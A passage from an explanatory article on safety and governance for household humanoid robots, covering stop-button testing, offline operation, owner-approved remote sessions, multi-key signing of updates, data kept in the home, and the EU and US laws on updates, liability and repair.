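An inspector could also test the stop button by disconnecting the robot from the internet, replacing its AI model with a program that keeps the arms moving, and pressing the button while the robot is in the middle of a step, on a rug and carrying a full pan. If the robot stopped safely 300 times in a row, the inspector could be 95% confident that it failed less than 1% of the time under those conditions. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 safe stops in a row. A buyer can do a simpler test by unplugging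 the router, putting down some cushions and pressing the button while the robot is walking.

No published standard sets a pass mark for such tests on a balancing robot. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is writing one, ISO 25785-1. It approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). The standard was a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned European version.

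Even the finished standard won't cover homes. The draft applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out household robots and robots that a person steers the whole time. ISO refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots. But Prather and Keller point out that ISO 13482 requires manufacturers to minimise instability without addressing robots that balance themselves. They found only one safety standard that doesn't exclude such robots, the American R15.08-1, which covers industrial robots and addresses only instability caused by a load. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists it as reaffirmed in 2026.

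Distance could protect people until better standards exist. Prather and Keller give the example of a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height. If somebody entered it, the robot would barely move. For the average humanoid, which is 163 centimetres tall, the zone would cover more than eight square metres. A factory can spare that much space, but in a kitchen people would enter the zone so often that the robot would get little done.

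### Giving tasks without a connection

An owner's power to give a robot tasks is only as reliable as the computers that interpret the owner's commands. Since an outside company controls a cloud model, the robot should be able to perform its core functions offline: walking, putting down what it is holding, returning to its charger, understanding simple commands and doing the chores it has already learned.

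Working offline makes the robot less capable. In tests, the small models that fit on a robot have generally judged danger less well than large ones, and they will probably handle fewer unusual requests. No remote helper can take over when the robot gets stuck. A more powerful onboard computer would help, but it would drain the battery faster. For example, a robot that draws 200 watts from an 800-watt-hour battery can work for four hours. If a larger computer added 100 watts, the robot would work for two hours and forty minutes.

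A robot that loses its connection should do fewer things rather than attempt the same things with poorer judgement. It could still fold laundry, for example, but not use the kettle. An owner who wants it to do more without an outside connection could link it over the home network to a larger computer in the house. This would cost more, but no outside company could switch the computer off.

To let each adult keep the robot out of their own room, the robot should store its no-go areas on board, and a program separate from the AI model should check every planned movement against them. That way, an unusually worded order to the model can't send the robot into a no-go area. For risky tasks, the robot could require a touch on its body or a confirmation in the app, because a recording can imitate the owner's voice.

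A buyer can test much of this in an afternoon by unplugging the router and asking the robot to do the chores it was bought to do. An inspector should also play the robot a recording of the owner's voice, and try to send it into a forbidden room by describing the room without naming it.

### Remote sessions that end by themselves

1X says that the owner must open each remote session with NEO, which is a good rule if the robot itself enforces it. If the developer's server decides who may connect, an intruder who controls the server can approve a connection. A better robot would create a new key for each session after the owner approved the helper, and stop accepting that key after, say, 45 minutes. An intruder might still impersonate the helper during a session that the owner had opened, but couldn't start one without the owner.

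Everyone present needs to know when somebody is watching through the robot's cameras. A warning light should share its power with the part that sends pictures out of the house. If it were wired to the cameras, it would always be on, because the robot needs them to walk. Outside a remote session, a separate chip could limit the robot's outgoing data to one kilobit a second. That is ample for brief reports on the battery and joints, but a minute of video at one megabit a second would take nearly 17 hours to send.

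This limit would prevent live viewing but not all spying. At one kilobit a second, a robot could still send a 50-kilobyte photograph in about seven minutes, or a written transcript of a conversation as fast as people spoke. A robot that relied on a cloud model and sent pictures to a data centre for every chore would have its warning light on all day, and residents would soon ignore the light.

If the connection drops during a session, the robot should stand still, as in the Siemens cell, where a missing regular signal counts as an order to stop. Any resident should be able to end a session with the stop button. The robot should then restart only with permission from somebody in the room, which Yarbo's lawnmowers did not require.

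The robot should record when each session began and ended, who opened it and which helper connected. The record doesn't need pictures. It should be stored where an abusive owner can't erase it, and any resident should be able to read it on the robot without the owner's password. Even the times could reveal when people were at home, so the robot might delete each entry after a year.

To test these controls, an inspector could ask the developer's staff to try to connect without approval, then to try to keep sending commands after the time limit. The inspector should also install a program that tries to send video while the light is off.

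### Why two of three keys are safer than one

To sign an update, the developer puts the file through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The robot has a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. If anybody alters the file, its fingerprint changes and the check fails.

The robot could require signatures from two of three separate keyholders instead of relying on a single signing key. If each key has a probability q of being stolen in a given year, and thefts are independent, an intruder gets at least two keys with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³. That is about 0.03% if q is 1%.

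A holder can also lose its key, for example if a fire destroys the only copy. If each holder has a 1% chance of losing its key each year, the four possible rules compare as follows.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that nobody can sign a repair |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

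Requiring two of three keys reduces both risks. In the earlier example of 100,000 robots, remote repairs stopped being worthwhile when the yearly chance of losing the whole fleet reached about 0.9%. If stolen keys were the only danger, the chance would be slightly above that limit with a single key and far below it with two of three.

The calculation depends on the holders being separate. A government order, or a flaw in a storage product that all three holders used, could expose all three keys at once. If the chance of such an event were 0.2%, the total risk would be about 0.23%. The holders might be the developer, an independent testing laboratory and a trustee for owners, with at least one in another country. The laboratory and the trustee could then issue a repair that the developer refused to sign.

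Dividing the signing keys between the developer and a laboratory doesn't help if the laboratory signs whatever the developer sends. The laboratory can test the robot's stop function, check that an update doesn't change the protected safety program, and look for new remote access. But it can't fully test a retrained AI model, so the second signature protects better against key theft and hidden features than against a model that makes the robot grip too hard.

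### The Update Framework as a working design

Engineers could base such a system for robots on existing designs. The Update Framework, a published design for software updates, is intended to keep devices safe as long as an attacker has fewer than the required number of keys. The Fuchsia operating system uses it, as described in *Software Update System*, and Uptane is a related standard for vehicles.

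The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* divides the work between four required roles, each with its own signed file:

- Root lists the trusted keys for every role and how many must sign.
- Targets lists the approved update files and their fingerprints.
- Snapshot records which versions of these lists belong together.
- Timestamp identifies the newest snapshot and expires quickly.

A robot would check the root file, the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets, in that order, before comparing the update with its approved fingerprint. Because the timestamp must be re-signed so often, its key can stay on a connected server. Someone who stole that key could hide new repairs from the robots for a time but couldn't approve a program. An early specification in the code repository of Nmap, a network-scanning program, advises keeping the root key offline because it is the hardest key to replace.

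Holders of the root keys can also delegate signing authority. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* explains how a software project can authorise particular people to sign releases, with every authorisation traceable to the root keys. On a humanoid, the hardware maker could sign the balance program and the model supplier could sign the AI model, so a thief who stole the supplier's key couldn't change how the robot balances. An owner could also have a key that is valid only for the AI model. The team in Delhi could then install the model it wanted, while changes to the stop, the warning light and the residents' no-go areas would still require the divided keys.

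The Update Framework doesn't by itself stop the key holders from sending one household a special version. A public log would make this much harder. It would list every release's fingerprint, signer and purpose, and nobody could remove an entry. The robot would reject any update missing from the log. Owners could check that their neighbours were getting the same software, and a developer that added remote steering would have to do so in public. Changes to a cloud model would need entries too, although the robot couldn't verify that the data centre was running the version in the log.

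Ordinary updates should wait for the owner's approval. An urgent repair could install without approval, but only if two key holders, including the laboratory, had marked it as urgent. It could only fix a flaw or remove abilities, for instance by lowering the weight the robot may lift, and it would wait until the robot was on its charger. A separate chip should control remote access and outgoing data, so that an update wrongly marked as urgent couldn't enable either.

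Owners also need to be able to restore the previous version if an update makes the robot worse. But The Update Framework blocks older software because an attacker could use it to bring back a flaw. The robot could keep the previous version in a separate part of its storage and let the owner restore it by pressing a button on the robot's body, unless two key holders had declared that version dangerous. The developer could also reissue the old program under a new version number.

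An inspector can test the whole arrangement by offering the robot updates it should reject, such as one with only one signature, one with a single altered character, one that is out of date and one that is missing from the log. A buyer can check the fingerprint the robot displays against the public log, then install an update and try to restore the previous version.

### Keeping the data at home

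A robot can look up where it last saw the keys without a cloud server, because its recordings are small enough to store on board. Four hours of video a day at one megabit a second comes to 1.8 gigabytes, so a month takes up 54 gigabytes, less than many phones hold.

The robot should encrypt what it stores, so that a burglar who steals it can't watch recordings of the home. The owner's key could unlock shared maps, but recordings of another adult should require that person's key. A backup elsewhere is useful in case of fire, but only the household should be able to decrypt it. The developer would still receive brief fault reports, and owners could choose to send a recording of a failure. Because the developer would receive fewer recordings, it would notice some faults later.

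An inspector could test these promises by recording everything the robot sends for a week and comparing it with the developer's list of what should leave the house. Mayoral-Vilches used similar monitoring to find the G1's undisclosed reports. Encryption would hide the contents from the inspector too, so the developer would have to provide a way to read the test robot's traffic. The inspector should also take apart two robots and check that they don't share a secret key. A buyer without an inspector's equipment can check the data counter on the router. A large upload on a day without a remote session is a reason to ask what was sent.

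### Leaving the developer

A developer should be able to stop providing a service without ending the other powers over the robot. In the simplest case, resale, the seller would start the transfer while standing next to the robot, which would then erase the old owner's recordings and disconnect every old phone. If the robot encrypts its storage, it can erase them quickly by destroying the decryption key. According to Global Times, China's proposed ethics standard would require erasure when a robot is scrapped, and the same requirement should apply to resale. The robot should keep its repair history and the latest version of its safety software. An inspector can test the transfer by trying to connect to the robot from the seller's phone.

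The transfer shouldn't require the developer's permission. The developer could ask for the new owner's address to send warnings, but the robot should keep working if the owner refuses to give it.

When support ends, owners need the software and the authority to change it. While the company is solvent, it should deposit with the trustee the program code, the AI model, the server software and the instructions for building an update. Owners would then not depend on a last update from a failing company, as Moxie's owners did.

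To hand over the developer's authority, the trustee and the laboratory could use The Update Framework to sign a new root file that replaces the developer's key with a repair company's. Publishing the developer's old signing key instead would be dangerous, because anybody could then sign updates. Owners who didn't want to rely on the repair company could add a key for the AI model in person. Robots shouldn't unlock automatically after some months without contact from the developer, because an intruder could trigger this by blocking their connection.

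Some services may still end. For example, a large cloud model could be too expensive for the trustee to run, and its supplier may not allow the developer to deposit a copy. An inspector can find out what would remain by blocking every server the developer runs and having the trustee try to build and install an update from the deposit. If the trustee fails while the developer's engineers can still help, it is unlikely to succeed after they leave.

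### Who would hold which power

The designs above would divide the powers as follows. No humanoid maker appears to offer the whole arrangement today.

| Power | Owner | Other people present | Developer | Laboratory and trustee | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stop the robot | Button, voice or app | Button or voice | Can sign a fleet-wide stop with one of the others | Can sign one together | Can order a recall but not send it |
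| To give it tasks | Sets chores and hours | Can keep it out of their own rooms | Sets the limits it ships with | None | None |
| To operate it remotely | Opens and ends sessions | See the light and can end a session | Only during an open session | None | None |
| To change its software | Approves ordinary updates; can replace the AI model | Keep protections that no owner can remove | Writes updates and signs with one of the others | Test and sign | Can demand a repair but not install it |
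| To see its data | Task records and shared maps | Their own recordings and the session record | Fault reports and what people choose to share | None | No access of its own |
| To withdraw services | Can leave at any time | Receive notice if they depend on the robot | Can end support after notice | Take over the software and keys | Can enforce the handover |

Suppose Marta buys a 30-kilogram robot for the house she shares with her father. On the first day she unplugs the router and presses the stop button, and the robot sits down. Her father sets his bedroom as a no-go area for the robot, and Marta can't undo this.

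In the spring, the developer discovers that the robot's left hand sometimes opens under load. The developer and the laboratory sign an urgent update that limits the hand to lifting two kilograms, and it installs overnight without Marta's approval. A full repair arrives three weeks later, together with a new feature that sends pictures of the fridge to a shop. Marta refuses the feature, and the developer has to offer the repair separately, since she would otherwise have to give up either her privacy or full use of the robot's hand.

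Marta opens a 45-minute session before a birthday dinner so a remote helper can use the robot to lay the table. A guest arrives early, sees the light and presses the button. The video ends, and the robot stands still with four plates in its hands until Marta takes them. Dinner is late, but the guest could stop the session without a password or anyone's permission.

Two years later she sells the robot to a neighbour, Tomas. The robot erases her recordings, and her phone can no longer connect to it. Tomas gives the developer his address so he can get safety warnings.

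The developer goes bankrupt the following winter. Another company buys its name and signing key and prepares an update that would put every robot on a monthly subscription. The laboratory and the trustee refuse to sign the update, so the robots reject it. The laboratory and the trustee then replace the bankrupt company's key with one from a repair firm, which charges owners a small fee for security fixes. Nobody pays for the cloud model, so Tomas's robot can no longer work out how to do a job it hasn't learned. It still loads the dishwasher and sits down when his daughter presses the button.

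## What the law would have to guarantee

The laboratory and the trustee could block the subscription on Tomas's robot because the developer had shared its signing authority with them before going out of business. No law appears to require developers to do that. A company that does so voluntarily can leave the arrangement out of its next model, change its terms, stop writing software fixes or sell itself to a buyer with other plans. The owners of Moxies and Roombas had no say when the companies behind them failed, so some protections have to be legal duties.

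The European Union has gone further in this direction than the United States. Its rules are spread over several laws with different starting dates, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, has already changed some of them.

### Five years of security repairs

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network or another device. It requires manufacturers to fix security flaws throughout a product's expected life, and for at least five years unless that life is shorter. They must tell buyers the month and year support ends, and keep each security update available for at least ten years.

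Where automatic security updates suit a product, the manufacturer must switch them on by default and give owners an easy way to turn them off or postpone them. It must also send security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. Separate updates would have helped Marta refuse the fridge pictures if the fault in her robot had been a security flaw. But the act deals with protection against intruders, and a robot hand that opens by itself is dangerous even when no intruder is involved.

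These product rules start on 11 December 2027. They generally won't cover products sold before then unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The duty to report attacks, however, applies to older products too, even after support has ended. It began on 11 September 2026, according to the cybersecurity agency NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

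Under European Union law, a manufacturer that learns of an attack through a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72. It must also inform affected users, and the authorities may do so if the company is slow. These reports could eventually show how often intruders get into robots. They will be much less useful for estimating how many robots are open to attack, because manufacturers must report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. Researchers found most of the robot flaws made public in 2025 and 2026, and few of those flaws would have met that test.

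### Remote control under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers what a machine does to the people around it. It applies from 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January, but according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, that date was a miscalculation that the EU corrected within a week of publishing the regulation.

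Manufacturers will have to design machines so that no connected device, whether nearby or remote, can create a hazard. An exoskeleton that accepts Bluetooth commands from anyone in range would probably not meet this requirement. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running, and must keep evidence of any change to its software, authorized or not.

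The Machinery Regulation's rules on stopping fit humanoids less well. An emergency stop must work at all times without creating new risks, and the machine must not drop anything it is holding. After a normal stop, the motors must lose power, so a humanoid might have to sit down first to comply. If current technology cannot meet one of the regulation's aims, the manufacturer must get as close to it as possible.

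Under the regulation, a remotely steered machine must stop automatically when it detects a fault in a safety-related part or when a regular confirming signal fails to arrive. A remote supervisor of an autonomous machine may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor's power is close to the narrow power to stop a robot that a public body would need for a recall.

But the supervisor must also be able to see the machine and the area where it works, and the machine must not operate while the supervisory function is off. This makes sense in a warehouse, but in a flat, a literal reading would let the robot work only while somebody could see into the room it was in. The rule applies only "where relevant", and the supervisor could be the owner with a phone, so it doesn't require giving the developer a view of anybody's home. A developer that wanted such a view could still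 cite a safety law to justify it.

The regulation may not apply to home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment, but it doesn't define "household appliance". A 30-kilogram robot that walks, carries hot food and connects by Wi-Fi could count as one because it does household work, though its dangers are more like those of factory machinery. The regulation also excludes machines specially built for military or police purposes, which matter most to anyone worried about a government using robots to hold on to power.

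### The AI Act and the Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would originally have applied its requirements for "high-risk" systems directly to AI that keeps a machine safe, such as a program that detects people in a robot's path. Since the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, few of the Act's articles apply directly to such systems in machinery. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

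The change means manufacturers won't have to follow two laws for the same part of a machine. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change's effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the Commission has done so, robots that count as machinery must meet the general safety rules, without the detailed requirements for AI.

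A home robot that counts as an appliance might be covered by neither law. The AI Act's high-risk rules for products also start on 2 August 2028, but they cover a product only if the law requires an outside body to assess it for risks to health or safety. Under the Omnibus, an assessment that covers only its radio doesn't count. Separate rules for uses such as recognising people's emotions, which could apply to companion robots, start on 2 December 2027.

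A buyer's protection therefore depends heavily on the date of sale.

| New robot sold in the EU in | New liability rules | Machinery Regulation, if it counts as machinery | Cyber Resilience Act | AI requirements for machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | No | No | Reporting only | No |
| February 2027 | Yes | Yes | Reporting only | No |
| January 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| September 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the Commission meets its deadline |

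### Why the power to update brings liability

A person injured by a robot will care most about who has to pay. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date settled by a correction in May. It works through national laws, which may depart from it only where it allows.

Under ordinary product liability, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the product was probably sound when it was sold. The directive removes this defence for faults in software, missing safety updates and faults in a digital service that the product needs, such as a cloud model, if these are within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies an update or a part itself, agrees to somebody else doing so, or is merely able to supply updates. A developer that keeps the signing key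 therefore remains liable for faults in the software after the sale.

This gives legal force to the idea that whoever controls a robot should answer for it. The directive also prevents a company from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so a cap like the $200 in 1X's pre-order terms would not protect a developer from these claims in the EU. Nor can a developer easily avoid liability by stopping updates, because the Cyber Resilience Act will require it to supply security fixes for years.

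It is not entirely clear whether the directive would treat a developer as having control under the shared signing keys proposed earlier. If an update needs two of three signatures, the developer can't release the update alone, but it can with the laboratory's help. A court would probably still find that the developer had control, since the definition includes supplying updates through a third party. Once the trustee had replaced the developer's key with a repair company's, the developer would have a much better argument that its control had ended.

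### A guest, a hot dish and a postponed update

Suppose Ana buys a robot in Lisbon in March 2028 from an American developer. In May the developer discovers that the robot's hand sometimes opens under load, and sends out an update to fix it. Ana taps "later" because she needs the robot for a dinner on Saturday. At the dinner the hand opens, and a hot casserole burns her friend Rui.

Rui can claim against the developer without proving that anyone was careless. He normally has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused his burns. But under the directive, courts must presume a defect if a product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, and dropping a casserole should qualify. He can also claim against the company that imported the robot. If the fault lay in an AI model from another firm, he can claim the full amount from either that firm or the developer, and leave them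 to split the cost between themselves.

The postponed update makes little difference to this claim. If the fault was in the robot when Ana bought it, the developer can't say that it appeared later. If an earlier update introduced the fault, the developer supplied that update. Ana's delay doesn't reduce what the developer owes Rui either, because an injured person's compensation isn't reduced when a third party also contributed to the harm. If the casserole had burnt Ana, a court could have reduced her compensation because she postponed the update.

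Ana may still have to pay something. The directive leaves other national law in place, so Rui could also sue her for negligence, and the developer could try to recover part of the money from her. Much would depend on the message she dismissed. Her delay would be hard to defend if the developer had warned her not to let the robot carry hot food until she installed the update, but easier if it had only told her that an update was available.

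The answer is less certain if the robot was safe when Ana bought it. Suppose criminals later find a way to take over its arms, the developer promptly releases an update to fix the flaw, Ana postpones installing it, and an intruder makes the robot throw the casserole. The developer can argue that no update was missing, because it had supplied one and only Ana could install it. Rui can reply that the developer could still update the robot and chose to let it keep carrying hot dishes without the fix. The directive's preamble favours the developer when an owner fails to install a safety update, but a preamble only guides the interpretation of the articles. It also doesn't settle whether postponing an update for a few days, on a screen the developer designed, should count as failing to install it.

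The Cyber Resilience Act makes this harder for Rui, because it requires the developer to let owners postpone security updates. The developer could then argue that it obeyed the Act and that the other law excuses it. Rui would be left with a claim against Ana, who may have no money or insurance. The developer could avoid much of the problem by limiting what the robot does until Ana installs the update, for example by stopping it from carrying anything hot, and a court might well ask why it hadn't done so.

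Rui may also have trouble finding out what happened. If the robot counts as machinery, its log of safety software versions must cover five years, but the Machinery Regulation requires this log only so that manufacturers can show national authorities that a machine complies. The liability directive lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has a plausible case. The developer might argue that the log is only for the authorities, which seems a weak argument but could delay the case.

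If Ana had installed her own AI model, the developer would have control over that model only if the developer had authorised or agreed to the installation. Giving the robot a slot for another computer probably isn't enough, but recommending a particular model and helping her install it might be. This gives cautious companies a reason to lock their robots against other models. Free software developed outside any business is exempt from the directive, so Rui may have no company to sue over the model. Ana wouldn't count as a manufacturer for changing a robot she uses only at home, but a firm that substantially modified robots and resold them would.

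The directive also limits compensation to injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. If an intruder had filmed Rui instead of burning him, Rui would usually have to rely on data protection law.

### Repair and software locks in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled whether software alone is a product. A guest in Ohio could still sue over a robot that dropped a hot dish. However, no general federal law appears to require years of updates for a home robot. The FCC's waiver permits updates to older foreign robots but does not require anyone to write them.

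Owners get more help from state repair laws. California, Minnesota, Oregon and several other states require the makers of many electronic products to provide owners and independent repairers with parts, tools and manuals. Oregon also limits manufacturers' use of software to reject replacement parts they haven't approved. The products covered vary by state, and lawmakers probably didn't have humanoid robots in mind when they wrote these laws.

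Federal copyright law limits what owners can do with these rights. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids people to break a digital lock that controls access to software, even on a machine they own. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, and the current set, from October 2024, includes one for repairing consumer devices and another for good-faith security research. The repair exemption covers returning a device to its original working order, so it probably wouldn't cover installing a new AI model in a robot. The exemptions also don't allow anyone to sell a tool for breaking the lock. If a robot stopped working when its maker closed, the owner might therefore have the right to unlock it but be unable to lawfully buy the program needed to do so.

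Manufacturers argue that easier access leads to unsafe modifications. Their argument is stronger for humanoids than for phones, because an amateur who changes the balance program could make the robot fall on a child. But this justifies locking only the balance and stop programs. The Machinery Regulation already does roughly this by requiring control systems to prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard. An American law could do the same, and require owners who replace the AI model to carry insurance for injuries to other people.

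### What no law yet provides

Neither legal system gives residents enough protection against the owner. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has entitled the user of a connected product, whether owner or renter, to obtain data it generates and pass it to another company. An owner could use this to switch to an independent repairer, but he could also try to use it to obtain recordings of his partner. The Act would require him to have a valid legal basis for receiving her personal data, but he wouldn't need to ask the developer for recordings already stored on a robot in his house. The EU's main data protection law gives her rights against the developer but largely exempts individuals' purely household use of data. Criminal law may help her if he stalks her, but no product rule guarantees her a warning light he can't disable or a bedroom he can't send the robot into.

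When a developer goes out of business, the law mainly requires it to tell people. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that is about to shut down and can no longer comply must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. The EU will therefore require the kind of warning that Embodied gave Moxie's owners as what it called a courtesy. But the act doesn't require the company to hand over its code or signing keys. Injured people are also poorly protected if every liable company is insolvent, because the Product Liability Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes but doesn't require them to. A developer should have to arrange insurance and deposit its software before it sells the first robot. Developers will object that the deposit exposes their most valuable secrets. A trustee could keep the software sealed until the company fails, though some risk of a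 leak would remain.

No law considered here limits how many robots one company may command at once. The Machinery Regulation requires a remote control to affect only the machine it is meant for, but this seems aimed at stray signals. A developer that deliberately sends the same order to 100,000 robots would mean it for all of them. The Cyber Resilience Act could offer a starting point, because it sets stricter assessment procedures for listed products, and one ground for listing a product is that its function could disrupt, control or damage many other products. The Commission can add categories to that list, and the systems that send commands to robot fleets might qualify. Listing them would make them more secure against intruders, but preventing misuse by the developer would also take a rule that no company or ministry can issue a fleet-wide order alone.

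Independent inspection is the most expensive of these missing protections. Suppose a laboratory charges €200,000 to examine each release and a developer publishes ten a year. The annual bill would be €2 million, which is €20 a robot for a fleet of 100,000 but €2,000 a robot for a fleet of 1,000. Requiring the same inspections of every maker could therefore drive out small companies and leave a few large ones in control of more robots. Concerns about cost were already among the EU's reasons for delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules. It would be fairer to require more inspection for larger fleets, since they can do more harm. Small makers could have a laboratory check only the stop function and the remote access, while the largest would need a laboratory to approve every release.

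The Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers assess most products themselves. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to examine certain machines, including parts whose safety functions rely on machine learning. But that examination happens before the sale, and a later change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it. A developer that plans from the start to retrain its robot's AI model every month may never have to show the new versions to anyone outside the company.
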